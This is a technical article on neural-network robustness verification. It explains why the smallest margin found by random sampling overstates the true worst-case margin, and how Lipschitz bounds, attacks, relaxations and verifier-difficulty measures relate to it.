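# The smallest margin found by sampling: what it shows about robustness and what it does not

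## Margins, worst cases and the bounds that can be put on them

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic tuned by training on examples. In many of them, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can switch the class. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. A classifier is robust at an input if no small change of an agreed kind makes it err there. People want to know whether a network is robust before they rely on it to help keep aircraft apart or read medical scans.

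Random trials cannot show that no perturbation will make a network fail. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, that harmful perturbations are fairly easy to compute, but that random perturbations are rarely harmful unless they are large. A network can therefore pass thousands of random trials and still fail on a perturbation found by deliberate search. Random trials are still easy to run, and a natural way to summarize them is to report the smallest lead that the correct class kept in any trial. Whether that figure measures how near the network came to failing depends on how the network behaves between the sampled inputs.

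### Scores, margins and the perturbation ball

For an input x the network computes one number per class, the scores (also "logits"), and predicts the class with the highest. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k and y for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

μ(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), taken over all k other than y.

The margin is positive when the network's answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. A margin of zero (a tie) counts as a failure, as it does in *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a set of test problems for programs that check networks.

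The allowed inputs form the perturbation ball, which contains every input within a fixed distance ε of the original input x₀. Distance here usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, so the ball is a box in which each coordinate differs from its original value by at most ε. A counterexample is a point in the ball whose margin is zero or negative.

The true minimum margin, M*, is the smallest margin over the whole ball. The network is robust at x₀ exactly when M* is positive. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion. The sampled minimum margin, M̂, is the smallest margin among finitely many points x₁, …, x_N drawn from the ball. The robustness radius is the distance from x₀ to the nearest misclassified point.

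Take a classifier with two input coordinates and three classes, A, B and C, of which A is correct. Let the scores be

f_A = 5x₁ + 2x₂, f_B = x₁ + 2.5, f_C = 1,

with x₀ = (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1. At x₀ the scores are 3.5, 3.0 and 1, so the margin is 0.5. B is the runner-up everywhere in the ball, and the margin comes to 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5. This is lowest where both coordinates are as small as the ball allows, at (0.4, 0.4). There A scores 2.8 and B scores 2.9, so M* = −0.1 and the corner is a counterexample. Now draw three samples, say (0.55, 0.47), (0.43, 0.52) and (0.46, 0.41). Their margins are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.16, which gives M̂ = 0.16, and the classifier gets all three right. The failing points fill a small triangle at the corner, 1/64 of the ball's area, and three uniform random samples miss it about 95 times in 100. Lowering both coordinates by t takes 6t off the margin, so the robustness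 radius is 0.5/6, or about 0.083.

Margins and radii are in different units. Multiplying every score in the example by ten changes neither the classifier's answers nor its robustness radius, but it raises M̂ from 0.16 to 1.6. A sampled minimum of 0.16 therefore can't be called small or large on its own. Converting it to a distance requires knowing how fast the margin can change.

### What a finite sample leaves open

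The samples are points of the ball, and the minimum over part of a set cannot lie below the minimum over all of it:

{x₁, …, x_N} ⊆ ball, hence M̂ ≥ M*.

If M̂ is zero or negative, so is M*, and the sample that produced M̂ is a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network once. If M̂ is positive, the inequality only shows that M* is at most M̂, so M* could still be positive or negative.

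One might hope that enough samples would settle the matter in practice, if not in logic. No finite number does so without some further assumption. Take any network that has a positive margin at each of N samples. Pick a point c of the ball that is not a sample, and a width w smaller than the distance from c to the nearest sample. Then subtract from the correct class's score the function

b(x) = σ( h − (h/w) · Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ| ),

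where the sum runs over the d coordinates of the input and σ(t) = max(t, 0). The function σ is the ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by zero. Since |t| = σ(t) + σ(−t), the bump b is itself a small ReLU network with 2d + 1 units, and adding it to a ReLU network gives another ReLU network.

The bump b has height h at c and is zero wherever the coordinate changes from c add up to w or more. Every sample differs from c by more than w in at least one coordinate, so b is zero at every sample and no sampled margin changes. At c the margin drops to μ(c) − h, which is negative once h exceeds μ(c), so the new network has a counterexample in the ball. Because the old and new networks agree on all N samples and have the same M̂, no calculation from the sampled margins alone can distinguish them.

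In a one-dimensional example, suppose the ball is the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and the margin is 1 everywhere in it. Four samples are taken, at 0.42, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.58. Now suppose the margin has a V-shaped notch in the widest gap between samples, 1.5 deep, with edges at 0.515 and 0.575 and its tip at 0.545. The margin falls to −0.5 at the tip and every point from 0.535 to 0.555 is a counterexample, but the margin at all four samples is still 1. A fifth sample in the notch would reveal it, but a narrower notch would fit into one of the remaining gaps.

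The argument concerns what follows from samples and does not show how often trained networks contain such notches. A notch need not come from deliberately editing the scores, since Zhou and colleagues produced hidden counterexamples by training alone. The argument also does not apply to statements about what share of the ball has a low margin, which random samples can support.

### What would turn samples into a proof

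The notch is steep. The margin falls by 1.5 over a distance of 0.03, a slope of 50, and a narrower gap would need a steeper notch to reach the same depth. A ceiling on the slope therefore limits what can hide between samples. That ceiling is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the margin can change per unit of distance moved:

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for any two points x and x′ of the ball.

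Suppose that L is known and that every point of the ball lies within r of some sample. Any point x then has a sample xᵢ nearby, and μ(x) ≥ μ(xᵢ) − Lr ≥ M̂ − Lr. As x was arbitrary,

M̂ − Lr ≤ M* ≤ M̂.

When M̂ is greater than Lr, the left side is positive, so the samples give a certificate, a proof that the margin is positive everywhere in the ball. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, prove the corresponding result for a regular grid: the smallest value on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most the Lipschitz constant times half the grid spacing. In the notch example, L is 50 and the widest gap gives r = 0.035, so Lr = 1.75 and an M̂ of 1 is too small to give a certificate. Six evenly spaced points would reduce Lr to 0.83, and one of them would fall at 0.55, inside the notch, where the margin is −0.25.

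A single sample is enough if the slope is small. With x₀ as the only sample, r equals ε and the condition becomes μ(x₀)/L > ε. This is essentially the main certificate in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues. They bound the slope of the scores instead of the margin, so their formula divides by a further factor, because the correct score may fall while a rival's rises. This factor is 2 when distance is measured by the largest change in any coordinate.

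For most networks one sample is not enough, and covering the ball densely takes many points. Each side of the ball is 2ε long and each grid point covers a stretch of 2r, so a grid needs ε/r points per coordinate, or (ε/r)^d points for d coordinates. With ε/r = 10, that is 100,000 points in 5 dimensions, which a computer can check in moments, but 10^784 points for a 28 by 28 pixel digit image, which has 784 coordinates. Random sampling needs even more points than a grid because random points clump and leave gaps.

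The number of samples needed to rule out a counterexample grows exponentially with the dimension d, however they are chosen. A short proof in *Lecture 1* (Nesterov, 2012), a set of slides on optimisation, carries over to margins. If the ball is divided into (ε/r)^d cells of half-width r and there are fewer samples than cells, some cell contains no sample. If every sample returns the same margin, no larger than Lr, a dip of slope L and depth Lr fits in that cell. The margin at the bottom of the dip is zero or negative, so a counterexample remains possible.

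Large margins reduce the number of samples needed, because a sample with margin m rules out counterexamples within m/L of it. In *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) work out how the number of evaluations needed for a certificate depends on the function. They study maximization, where the risk is that sampling misses a high value rather than, as with margins, a low one. For a constant function, one evaluation finds the optimum, but certifying it to accuracy a takes about (L/a)^d evaluations. A certificate of given accuracy takes the most evaluations when all the samples return nearly the same value, although such results look reassuring.

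L is also hard to determine. Every network built from standard layers has such a constant (attention layers, which language models use, are an exception), but Brau and colleagues point out that its value is unknown after training. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound that is typically far too large, and each doubling of L halves the permitted r and multiplies the number of grid points by 2^d. Computing L exactly is not a practical solution in general. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that this is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for convex ReLU networks with two layers. On standard assumptions, the running time therefore grows as a power of the network's size, and that power must rise with the number of inputs.

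A network with very few inputs can be checked without L. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five inputs, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft. They put a layer in front of the network that rounds each input to a grid, which leaves 860,672 possible input states, and ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds on one processor core. The check is exact because the network in the aircraft rounds its inputs too. A notch between grid points could do no harm, because the inner network never receives values from there. However, the network with rounding differs from the original, and the method only works when there are few enough input states to enumerate.

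### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exact values

Sampling is one of several ways to bound M*, and what a result proves depends on whether the method bounds M* from above or below.

| Method | What it returns | If positive | If zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Upper bound on M* (this is M̂) | Undecided | Counterexample found |
| Attack | Upper bound on M* | Undecided | Counterexample found |
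| Relaxation | Lower bound on M* | Certificate | Undecided |
| Exact method | M* or its sign | Certificate | Counterexample exists |

Many papers maximise an error measure instead of minimising a margin. The logic is the same, but attacks then give lower bounds on the maximum and relaxations give upper bounds, as in the online tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models*.

Unlike random sampling, an attack chooses its points to raise the network's error. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses one such method, projected gradient descent, both to attack networks and to train them. The method starts from a random point of the ball and computes how the error changes with each coordinate. It moves every coordinate a small fixed step in the direction that raises the error, puts the point back into the ball if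 it has left, and repeats. The whole search is often run from many random starts. Every point it evaluates is in the ball, so the smallest margin it finds is an upper bound on M*, as M̂ is, though usually a closer one.

Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 starting points for each of several images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, without outliers. They concede that isolated points with a much larger error may still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an attack missing a perturbation that causes an error. Using 200 steps and 10 restarts, the attack found no perturbation that made the network misclassify an image of an eight, but exhaustive search found one within the same size limit that made the network classify the image as a two.

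A relaxation gives a lower bound on the smallest margin by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce with a simpler, larger set that contains it. Interval bound propagation, the relaxation that Gowal and colleagues study, replaces each unit's value with a range. It starts from x₀ ± ε and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take if the units before it varied independently within their own ranges. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

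In the two-coordinate example, A's score ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 and B's from 2.9 to 3.1, so the lower bound on the margin is 2.8 − 3.1 = −0.3, while the true minimum is −0.1. The bound is loose because A's lowest score needs x₁ = 0.4 and B's highest needs x₁ = 0.6, and no single input has both. A loose bound can fail to certify a robust classifier. At ε = 0.07 the classifier is robust, with M* = 0.08, but the interval bound is −0.06, which is inconclusive. At ε = 0.06 the bound is 0.02, which certifies robustness. Gowal and colleagues avoid this source of looseness by folding the subtraction of scores into the last layer before they compute ranges, but the same problem still occurs in earlier layers.

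A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the ball holds no counterexample, and it is sound if it never claims a proof when a counterexample exists. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) explains that a method that returns a lower bound is sound but not complete, meaning that it can fail to settle a case, whereas one that returns the exact minimum is both. Settling every case is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time of every known method that does it can grow exponentially in the worst case. Many exact methods use both lower and upper bounds. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes a scheme in which the program stops with "verified" once the lower bound is positive and with "not verified" once the upper bound is zero or negative. Otherwise it splits the problem and bounds the pieces. The survey cautions that even methods called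 "exact" are subject to rounding in computer arithmetic, which alone has made some complete verifiers unsound.

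## A sampled minimum used to grade how hard a network is to verify

A verifier may solve one problem in two seconds and time out on another after ten minutes, and network size is a poor guide to which will happen. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives an early example with two networks that have the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One took 3.5 seconds on average to verify, and the other took 135.7. In the slower network, about 546 ReLUs could receive either a positive or a negative input within the perturbation ball, compared with about 121 in the faster one. The verifier might have to consider both cases for each of these ReLUs.

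Troxell and colleagues try to explain such differences with the Difficulty Profile, a set of five measurements. Each profile describes one instance, which consists of a network, an input, the input's correct class and a perturbation ball. The profile accompanies VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds networks known to be robust so that a verifier's wrong answers can be detected. The first measurement in the profile is M̂.

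### How the estimate is made

A program draws N points from the ball, some uniformly and some by boundary-biased sampling, which favours points on or near the surface. It computes the margin at each point and keeps the smallest. The paper does not give N, the proportion of points drawn by each method or the rule for choosing the boundary-biased points.

M̂ depends on both the number of samples and the mixture of sample types. Adding samples can lower M̂ but never raise it, so two values are comparable only if they come from the same number of samples. In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, with ε = 0.1, three uniform samples find a counterexample about 5 times in 100. Replacing one of them with a randomly chosen corner of the ball raises the chance to about 27 in 100, because one of the four corners is a counterexample. Corners help in this example because the margin falls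 steadily towards one of them, but they would not help to find a dip in the middle of the ball.

Troxell and colleagues take a small positive M̂ to suggest that the instance is close to a counterexample, and a negative M̂ to indicate that sampling has already found one. They describe M̂ as a "verifier-agnostic proxy for proximity to the decision boundary", which is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, and state that it is not meant as a certificate of robustness.

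They also tried the mean margin of the samples but dropped it because a single region of low margin can make an instance hard even when the average is high. In the notch example of the previous section, the margin falls to −0.5, but its mean over the whole interval is 0.775, which does not reveal the failure. This is a good reason to prefer the true minimum to the true mean, but a weaker reason to prefer the sampled minimum to the sampled mean, since both are 1 for the four samples in that example.

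### The other four components

| Component | Calculation | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled minimum margin, M̂ | Smallest margin among the samples | A small value means little room before failure |
| Relative interval gap, G | M̂ minus the lower bound from interval propagation, divided by the size of M̂ | A large value means that simple relaxations are loose |
| Unstable fraction, U | Share of nonlinear units whose slope may change within the ball | A large value means more cases to split |
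| Local-region complexity, A | Logarithm of the number of distinct gradients among the samples, after rescaling and rounding | A large value means that the network behaves differently in different parts of the ball |
| Effective gradient dimension, d_eff | Squared sum of the gradient's absolute entries divided by its squared length, averaged over the samples | A large value means that many coordinates affect the margin |

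The gradient lists how fast the margin changes with each input coordinate. If only one coordinate matters, d_eff is 1, and if r coordinates matter equally, it is r. In the two-coordinate example, the margin is 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5, so the gradient is (4, 2) and d_eff is (4 + 2)² / (4² + 2²) = 36/20 = 1.8. This measure is useful because a verifier can often handle one or two influential coordinates by splitting the ball along them, but has no good place to split when the margin depends a little on hundreds of coordinates. In a box-shaped ball, if every coordinate moves in its worst direction, the margin can fall, to a first approximation, by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries.

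A small constant η in the denominators of G and d_eff prevents division by zero. Without it, d_eff would be at least 1 for any nonzero gradient. Troxell and colleagues report d_eff values near 0 for one family of their networks, so the gradients at most of the samples must have been zero or tiny.

M̂ also enters the relative interval gap. If B is the lower bound from interval propagation, then

G = (M̂ − B) / (|M̂| + η).

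The numerator is meant to measure how much of the margin the relaxation loses. That loss is M* − B, but M* is unknown, so the numerator uses M̂ instead. Any error in M̂ therefore becomes an error in G.

The two-coordinate classifier at ε = 0.07 illustrates the size of the error. It is robust there, with M* = 0.08 and B = −0.06. Suppose the three samples are (0.535, 0.479), (0.451, 0.514) and (0.472, 0.437). Their margins are 0.598, 0.332 and 0.262, so M̂ is 0.262, more than three times M*. Leaving out η, the gap G is 0.322/0.262, or about 1.23. With M* in place of M̂, it would be 0.14/0.08 = 1.75. When B is negative and M̂ is positive, as here, G equals 1 + |B|/M̂, so overestimating the margin always lowers G. If the samples miss an instance's worst region, the instance will therefore appear easier on both measures.

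G also becomes very large when M̂ is close to zero, however good the relaxation is. The last 16 instances of MNIST_fc, a benchmark of networks that classify handwritten digits, all have a G of at least 200,000. Troxell and colleagues take this to suggest that extreme looseness is the main obstacle to verifying them. They may well be right, but a G of 200,000 can come from an M̂ of 1 and a bound B of about −200,000, or from an M̂ of 0.001 and a B of about −200. Telling these cases apart requires knowing B. Troxell and colleagues rejected another candidate measure, which combined small margins with loose bounds, because it was too sensitive when M̂ was small, but G has the same weakness because it divides by M̂.

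The unstable fraction is the only component that does not depend on the samples, because A and d_eff use the same sampled points as M̂. Cutting a narrow notch between the samples, as in the previous section, would leave M̂ and d_eff unchanged. The profile would still change because interval propagation covers the entire ball. The lower bound B would fall by the height of the notch, and the units that make the notch would count as unstable.

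### Why a margin is not a distance

M̂ is a difference between scores, although "close to a counterexample" sounds like a statement about distance in the input space. As the previous section noted, multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies M̂ by 100 without moving the decision boundary. The verifier's task also stays the same, apart from any rounding effects, because its bounds on the margin grow by the same factor and keep their signs.

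Of the five components, only M̂ changes under this rescaling. G and d_eff are ratios whose numerator and denominator grow together (as long as η is negligible), A divides each gradient by a Lipschitz constant that also grows a hundredfold, and U concerns units in earlier layers. Troxell and colleagues replaced the raw interval gap with the relative one because the scale of the scores strongly affects raw gaps, and they dropped the length of the gradient partly for the same reason. They kept M̂, although the same objection applies to it.

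Even when the true minimum is known, differences in scale can make the instance with the larger margin the one closer to failure. The two-coordinate classifier at ε = 0.07 has an M* of 0.08, and its nearest misclassified point is at a distance of 0.0833, which is 0.0133 beyond the surface of the ball. Multiplying the scores by 100 and enlarging the ball to ε = 0.08 raises M* to 2, which is 25 times as large, but leaves the nearest misclassified point only 0.0033 beyond the surface, a quarter of the earlier distance.

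Converting a margin into a distance requires the Lipschitz constant L. Suppose that M* is positive and let z be any misclassified point. Since z is outside the ball, the straight line from x₀ to z crosses the surface of the ball at some point p, at distance ε from x₀. The margin at p is at least M*, and the margin at z is zero or negative, so

M* ≤ μ(p) ≤ μ(p) − μ(z) ≤ L · ‖p − z‖.

The distance from p to z is therefore at least M*/L. The line is straight, so the distance from x₀ to z is ε plus the distance from p to z. This holds for every misclassified z, which gives

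robustness radius ≥ ε + M*/L.

Here L must also limit the slope outside the ball, along the line from p to z. In the two-coordinate example L is 6, and at ε = 0.07 the formula gives 0.07 + 0.08/6 = 0.0833, which is exactly the robustness radius.

The first inequality in the chain is no longer guaranteed if M̂ replaces M*. The margin at p is at least M* because M* is the minimum over the whole ball, but it can be smaller than M̂ unless p is one of the samples. The three samples above would give 0.07 + 0.262/6 = 0.114, but the classifier already fails at 0.0833. Any error is in the unsafe direction because M̂ is never below M*.

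The sampled minimum does give a guarantee if every point of the ball lies within r of some sample. As the previous section showed, M* is then at least M̂ − Lr, so the robustness radius is at least ε − r + M̂/L if M̂ > Lr. With x₀ as the only sample, this reduces to the single-point bound μ(x₀)/L.

All of these are lower bounds on the distance. A small margin gives no upper bound, because L only limits how fast the margin can fall, and the margin may not fall at all. In one family of networks that Troxell and colleagues built, the designer chooses a constant that is both the margin at x₀ and the lowest margin at any input. At the lowest value they used, 0.00001, M* is also 0.00001, but there is no counterexample at any distance.

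They did test a ratio between the margin and the Lipschitz constant L, but discarded it because estimates of L were loose and depended on scale. The complaint about looseness is fair, but scale dependence affects the ratio much less than L alone, because multiplying the scores by 100 multiplies both L and the margin by 100. Another candidate compared the margin with the drop that the gradient predicts across the ball. If the margin is linear in the input, the margin at x₀ divided by this drop is greater than 1 exactly when the ball contains no counterexample, whatever the scale of the scores. They rejected this candidate too, because it mixed several effects that they wanted to measure separately. That choice makes sense for a profile meant to diagnose why verifiers are slow, but it leaves M̂ without the information needed to convert it into a distance.

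### Whether it predicts slow verification

M̂ could still be useful if it showed which instances will be hard to verify. Troxell and colleagues computed the profile for 225 constructed instances from nine families and for two existing benchmarks, MNIST_fc (90 instances) and oval21 (30 image-classification problems). They then ran five verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum) with a time limit of 600 seconds for each constructed instance and 360 seconds for each of the others. The existing benchmarks left many failures to explain, since the best verifier on each solved 47 of 90 instances on MNIST_fc and 20 of 30 on oval21.

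For each component they calculated the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. Here the AUC is the probability that a random timed-out instance has a higher value of the component than a random solved instance. A value of 0.5 means that the component does not separate the groups. Instances with small margins are supposed to be harder to verify, so M̂ should have an AUC below 0.5 if it works as intended.

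The AUC depends only on how the component orders the instances. Multiplying every margin by the same factor would not change it, but multiplying only one network's margins could, which matters when comparing across benchmarks. The designer's constant alone ranges from 0.00001 to 100 in the family that uses it, so M̂ may partly reflect how someone chose to scale the scores. The constructed instances are also all meant to be robust, so M̂ should be positive on all of them, and they cannot show how often sampling finds a real counterexample.

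The study explains particular timeouts with other components. It attributes the hard MNIST_fc instances to a large G, and points to a d_eff above 1,000 for seven oval21 instances that at most two verifiers could certify. It also finds that the unstable fraction has little effect on the timeout rate when d_eff is small. M̂ enters these explanations only through G.

A further experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence that distance from the boundary matters. They took networks whose scores are polynomials in the input and placed the ball a chosen distance from a known point of the decision boundary. With a gap of 0.005, α,β-CROWN certified all five instances within 300 seconds. With a gap of 0.001 it certified four, and with 0.0001 only one. The test is small, and the ball's radius also grew from 0.015 to 0.0199 as the gap shrank, so the gap may not account for the whole effect.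 The degree of the polynomial also affects difficulty. With the gap held at 0.005, raising the degree from 16 to 22 cut the number certified from five to two. Because the gap is a distance between inputs, the result supports the idea behind the proxy more than it supports M̂ itself.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a model to predict, while a verifier was running, whether it would run out of time. They stopped the runs that seemed unlikely to finish in time, which cut running time by 64% on average and lost few solved instances. Two of the model's inputs were closely related to M̂. One was the margin at x₀, which is M̂ with a single sample, and which they too describe as a proxy for closeness to the decision boundary. The other was the lowest margin that an attack had found.

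For α,β-CROWN, the margin at x₀ was among the less useful inputs. The attack's margin mattered more, especially on two small networks where the verifier used an exact solver part of the time. Without the attack's margin, the method took longer and solved fewer instances. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that the attack's margin captures the same property as the margin at x₀, but better. The margin at x₀ was more useful for another verifier, VeriNet, which they attribute to VeriNet's weak built-in attack. Measurements of the search in progress, such as the number of pieces into which the verifier had split the problem, were the most informative overall. Kaulen and colleagues did not test a minimum over random samples, but their results suggest that the tightness of the upper bound on M* matters, and random samples usually give a looser bound than an attack.

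Their design also avoided the problem of scale. They trained a separate model for each benchmark and verifier, and each benchmark had a single network, so all the margins used in a given model came from the same network's scores.

M̂ is most useful under those conditions. Computing it takes N runs of the network, which is usually little work compared with running a verifier for ten minutes. It needs no access to a verifier, and it works on networks that a verifier cannot load. Of the 225 constructed instances, Marabou returned an error or lacked support for 57, and nnenum for 77. A negative M̂ also shows immediately that the network is not robust on that instance, so it is worth doing a short round of sampling before a long verification run.

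Within one network, with the same ε and the same sampling scheme, a lower M̂ may well pick out the harder inputs, and it does so if M̂ exceeds M* by about the same amount for each of them. If the margin is linear in the input and the program shifts the same set of sample points to each new centre, the excess is identical for every x₀, so M̂ ranks the inputs exactly as M* does. But the margin at x₀ gives the same ranking from a single run of the network. Sampling improves on it only where the margin curves or bends differently from one ball to the next, and there the excess can differ too. An attack's margin would meet the requirement that a component not depend on a verifier's internals, and would usually be closer to M*, but each sample would take more computation.

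## A linear classifier: how far random samples fall short

For a classifier whose margin is linear in the input, a short formula gives the true minimum M*, so we can calculate how far above it the sampled minimum M̂ will lie. The gap is small with five input coordinates, but with the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, M̂ can be comfortably positive after a million samples even though the classifier misclassifies points well inside the ball.

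### The exact minimum

Let m be the margin at x₀, and let δ be the perturbation, the difference between a point of the ball and x₀. A linear margin has the same gradient w everywhere, so

μ(x₀ + δ) = m + w·δ = m + w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Each coordinate adds its own term, and the limit on one coordinate does not depend on the others. The term wᵢδᵢ is lowest when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, which makes it −ε|wᵢ|. Adding the terms gives

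M* = m − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|.

The minimum lies at a corner of the ball, where every coordinate has moved by the full ε. The same reasoning gives the robustness radius, m/‖w‖₁. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that as the ball grows, it first touches a flat decision boundary at a corner, when ε reaches this radius.

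A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, m is 50, and ε is 8/255, or eight brightness steps on the usual scale. The margin can then drop by 3,072 × 8/255 = 96.4, so M* is −46.4. The robustness radius is 50/3,072, or 0.0163, about half of ε.

A program that has the gradient can find the worst corner in one step. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), uses the sign of the gradient to move every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction. For a linear model, this is exactly the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

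### What a million samples find

Uniform sampling draws each δᵢ independently and evenly between −ε and ε. Such a draw has mean zero and variance ε²/3. The variances of independent terms add up, so w·δ has variance ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²)/3. Writing ‖w‖₂ for the square root of the sum of squares, the standard deviation is

σ = ε‖w‖₂/√3 for uniform samples.

Corner sampling sets each δᵢ to −ε or +ε with equal chance. Each coordinate then has variance ε², and

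σ = ε‖w‖₂ for random corners.

In the example, ‖w‖₂ is √3,072, or 55.4, so σ is 1.00 for uniform samples and 1.74 for corners. The drop to the true minimum is 96.4. It is much larger because every coordinate lowers the margin at the worst corner, whereas in a random sample about half of the coordinates raise it and cancel most of the decrease from the others.

A sum of thousands of similar independent terms follows the normal distribution closely. The lowest of N samples therefore lies, on average, about c_N standard deviations below m, where c_N is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution:

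M̂ ≈ m − c_N · σ.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives c_N ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ for up to 100 million draws. For a million draws, the formula gives 4.87, and the exact value is about 4.86.

| Samples | c_N | M̂, uniform | M̂, random corners | M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 46.7 | 44.4 | −46.4 |
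| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 45.1 | 41.5 | −46.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.69 | 44.3 | 40.1 | −46.4 |

The largest drop found in a million uniform samples is about 5% of the true drop, and in a million random corners it is about 9%. Taking a hundred times as many samples adds less than two percentage points, because c_N grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N). Repeating the experiment does not reveal the error either, because the lowest margin in a million uniform samples varies by only about a quarter of a standard deviation from run to run. Ten runs would agree closely even though each would be wrong by about 90 standard deviations.

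A corner is a counterexample here only if at least 2,333 of its 3,072 coordinates have moved in the harmful direction. A random corner has about 1,536 such coordinates on average, with a standard deviation of about 28. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance that a random corner is a counterexample below 10⁻¹⁷⁹.

In this example, a million random corners will usually include a counterexample if m is below about 8, and the classifier is robust if m is above 96.4. For nearly all values in between, the classifier has counterexamples but the samples miss them. M̂ is about m minus 8.5 whether or not the classifier is robust.

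### Faces, corners and spheres

The worst point is on the surface of the ball, but biasing samples toward the surface would change little, because most uniform samples are already close to it. The lecture notes *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* explain that shrinking any d-dimensional shape by a factor of 1 − t leaves only (1 − t)^d of its volume. With t = 0.001 and d = 3,072, that is 4.6%, so about 95% of uniform samples from the box have at least one coordinate within 0.1% of its limit.

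A program can put a sample exactly on a face by moving one randomly chosen coordinate to its limit, or by stretching the whole perturbation until some coordinate reaches its limit. Either method increases the typical drop by about 0.03%, which lowers M̂ by less than 0.002 in the example.

Corner sampling does better because it moves every coordinate to its limit. A typical uniform sample lies next to a face, but its straight-line distance from x₀ is only about 1.00, while every corner is 1.74 away. That ratio, √3, accounts for the whole gain from corner sampling. A mixture of half a million uniform samples and half a million corners would keep most of the gain, with M̂ at about 41.8 instead of 41.5. Schemes described as "boundary-biased" can therefore give quite different results. Both the 0.03% and the √3 are small next to the factor of 11 between the corner samples' drop and the true one.

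In a Euclidean ball, which limits the straight-line length of δ to some ρ, even sampling only from the surface gains almost nothing. The worst perturbation has length ρ and points directly opposite w, so the true minimum is m − ρ‖w‖₂. The standard deviation of w·δ is ρ‖w‖₂/√(d + 2) for uniform samples from the ball and ρ‖w‖₂/√d for samples from its surface, a difference of 0.03% when d is 3,072. For any weights, the largest drop found by either method is about c_N/√d of the true drop, or 8.8% for a million samples.

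With ρ = 1.74, the sphere passes through the corners of the box, and the numbers match those for corner sampling: M* is −46.4 and M̂ is about 41.5. The samples have nearly the full length, but even the best of a million is about 85 degrees away from the worst perturbation.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, bound the chance that a uniform sample from a Euclidean ball crosses a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance a from x₀, the chance is at most

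½ (1 − a²/ρ²)^(d/2).

In the example, a is 50/55.4, or 0.90, so the chance is less than 10⁻²⁰⁹. Sutton and colleagues argue that sampling from a cube does not avoid the problem, because in high dimensions nearly all random points in a cube are almost the same distance from its center, so they behave much like points from a ball.

### The effective gradient dimension sets the shortfall

The dimension d of the input enters the Euclidean result directly. In a box, what matters is how many coordinates share the influence on the margin. Dividing the drop that random corners find by the true drop gives

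c_N · ε‖w‖₂ / (ε‖w‖₁) = c_N/√d_eff,

where d_eff = ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂² is the effective gradient dimension from the Difficulty Profile. For uniform samples the fraction is c_N/√(3d_eff). The shortfall, for random corners, is therefore

M̂ − M* ≈ ε‖w‖₁ · (1 − c_N/√d_eff).

The normal approximation behind this formula requires many coordinates with similar influence. A cruder bound holds for any weights, which is that the largest drop among N random corners is on average at most a fraction √(2 ln N/d_eff) of the worst-case drop. For a million samples, √(2 ln N) is 5.26, not much above c_N.

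| d_eff | Share of the drop found by a million uniform samples | By a million random corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 28% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 15% |
| 3,072 | 5% | 9% |
| 150,528 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The last row corresponds to a 224 by 224 colour image with equal weights. The row for d_eff = 1 applies to an image of any size if the classifier uses only one of the image's values. Franceschi and colleagues point out that the problem is then one-dimensional and that random noise is as harmful as the worst case.

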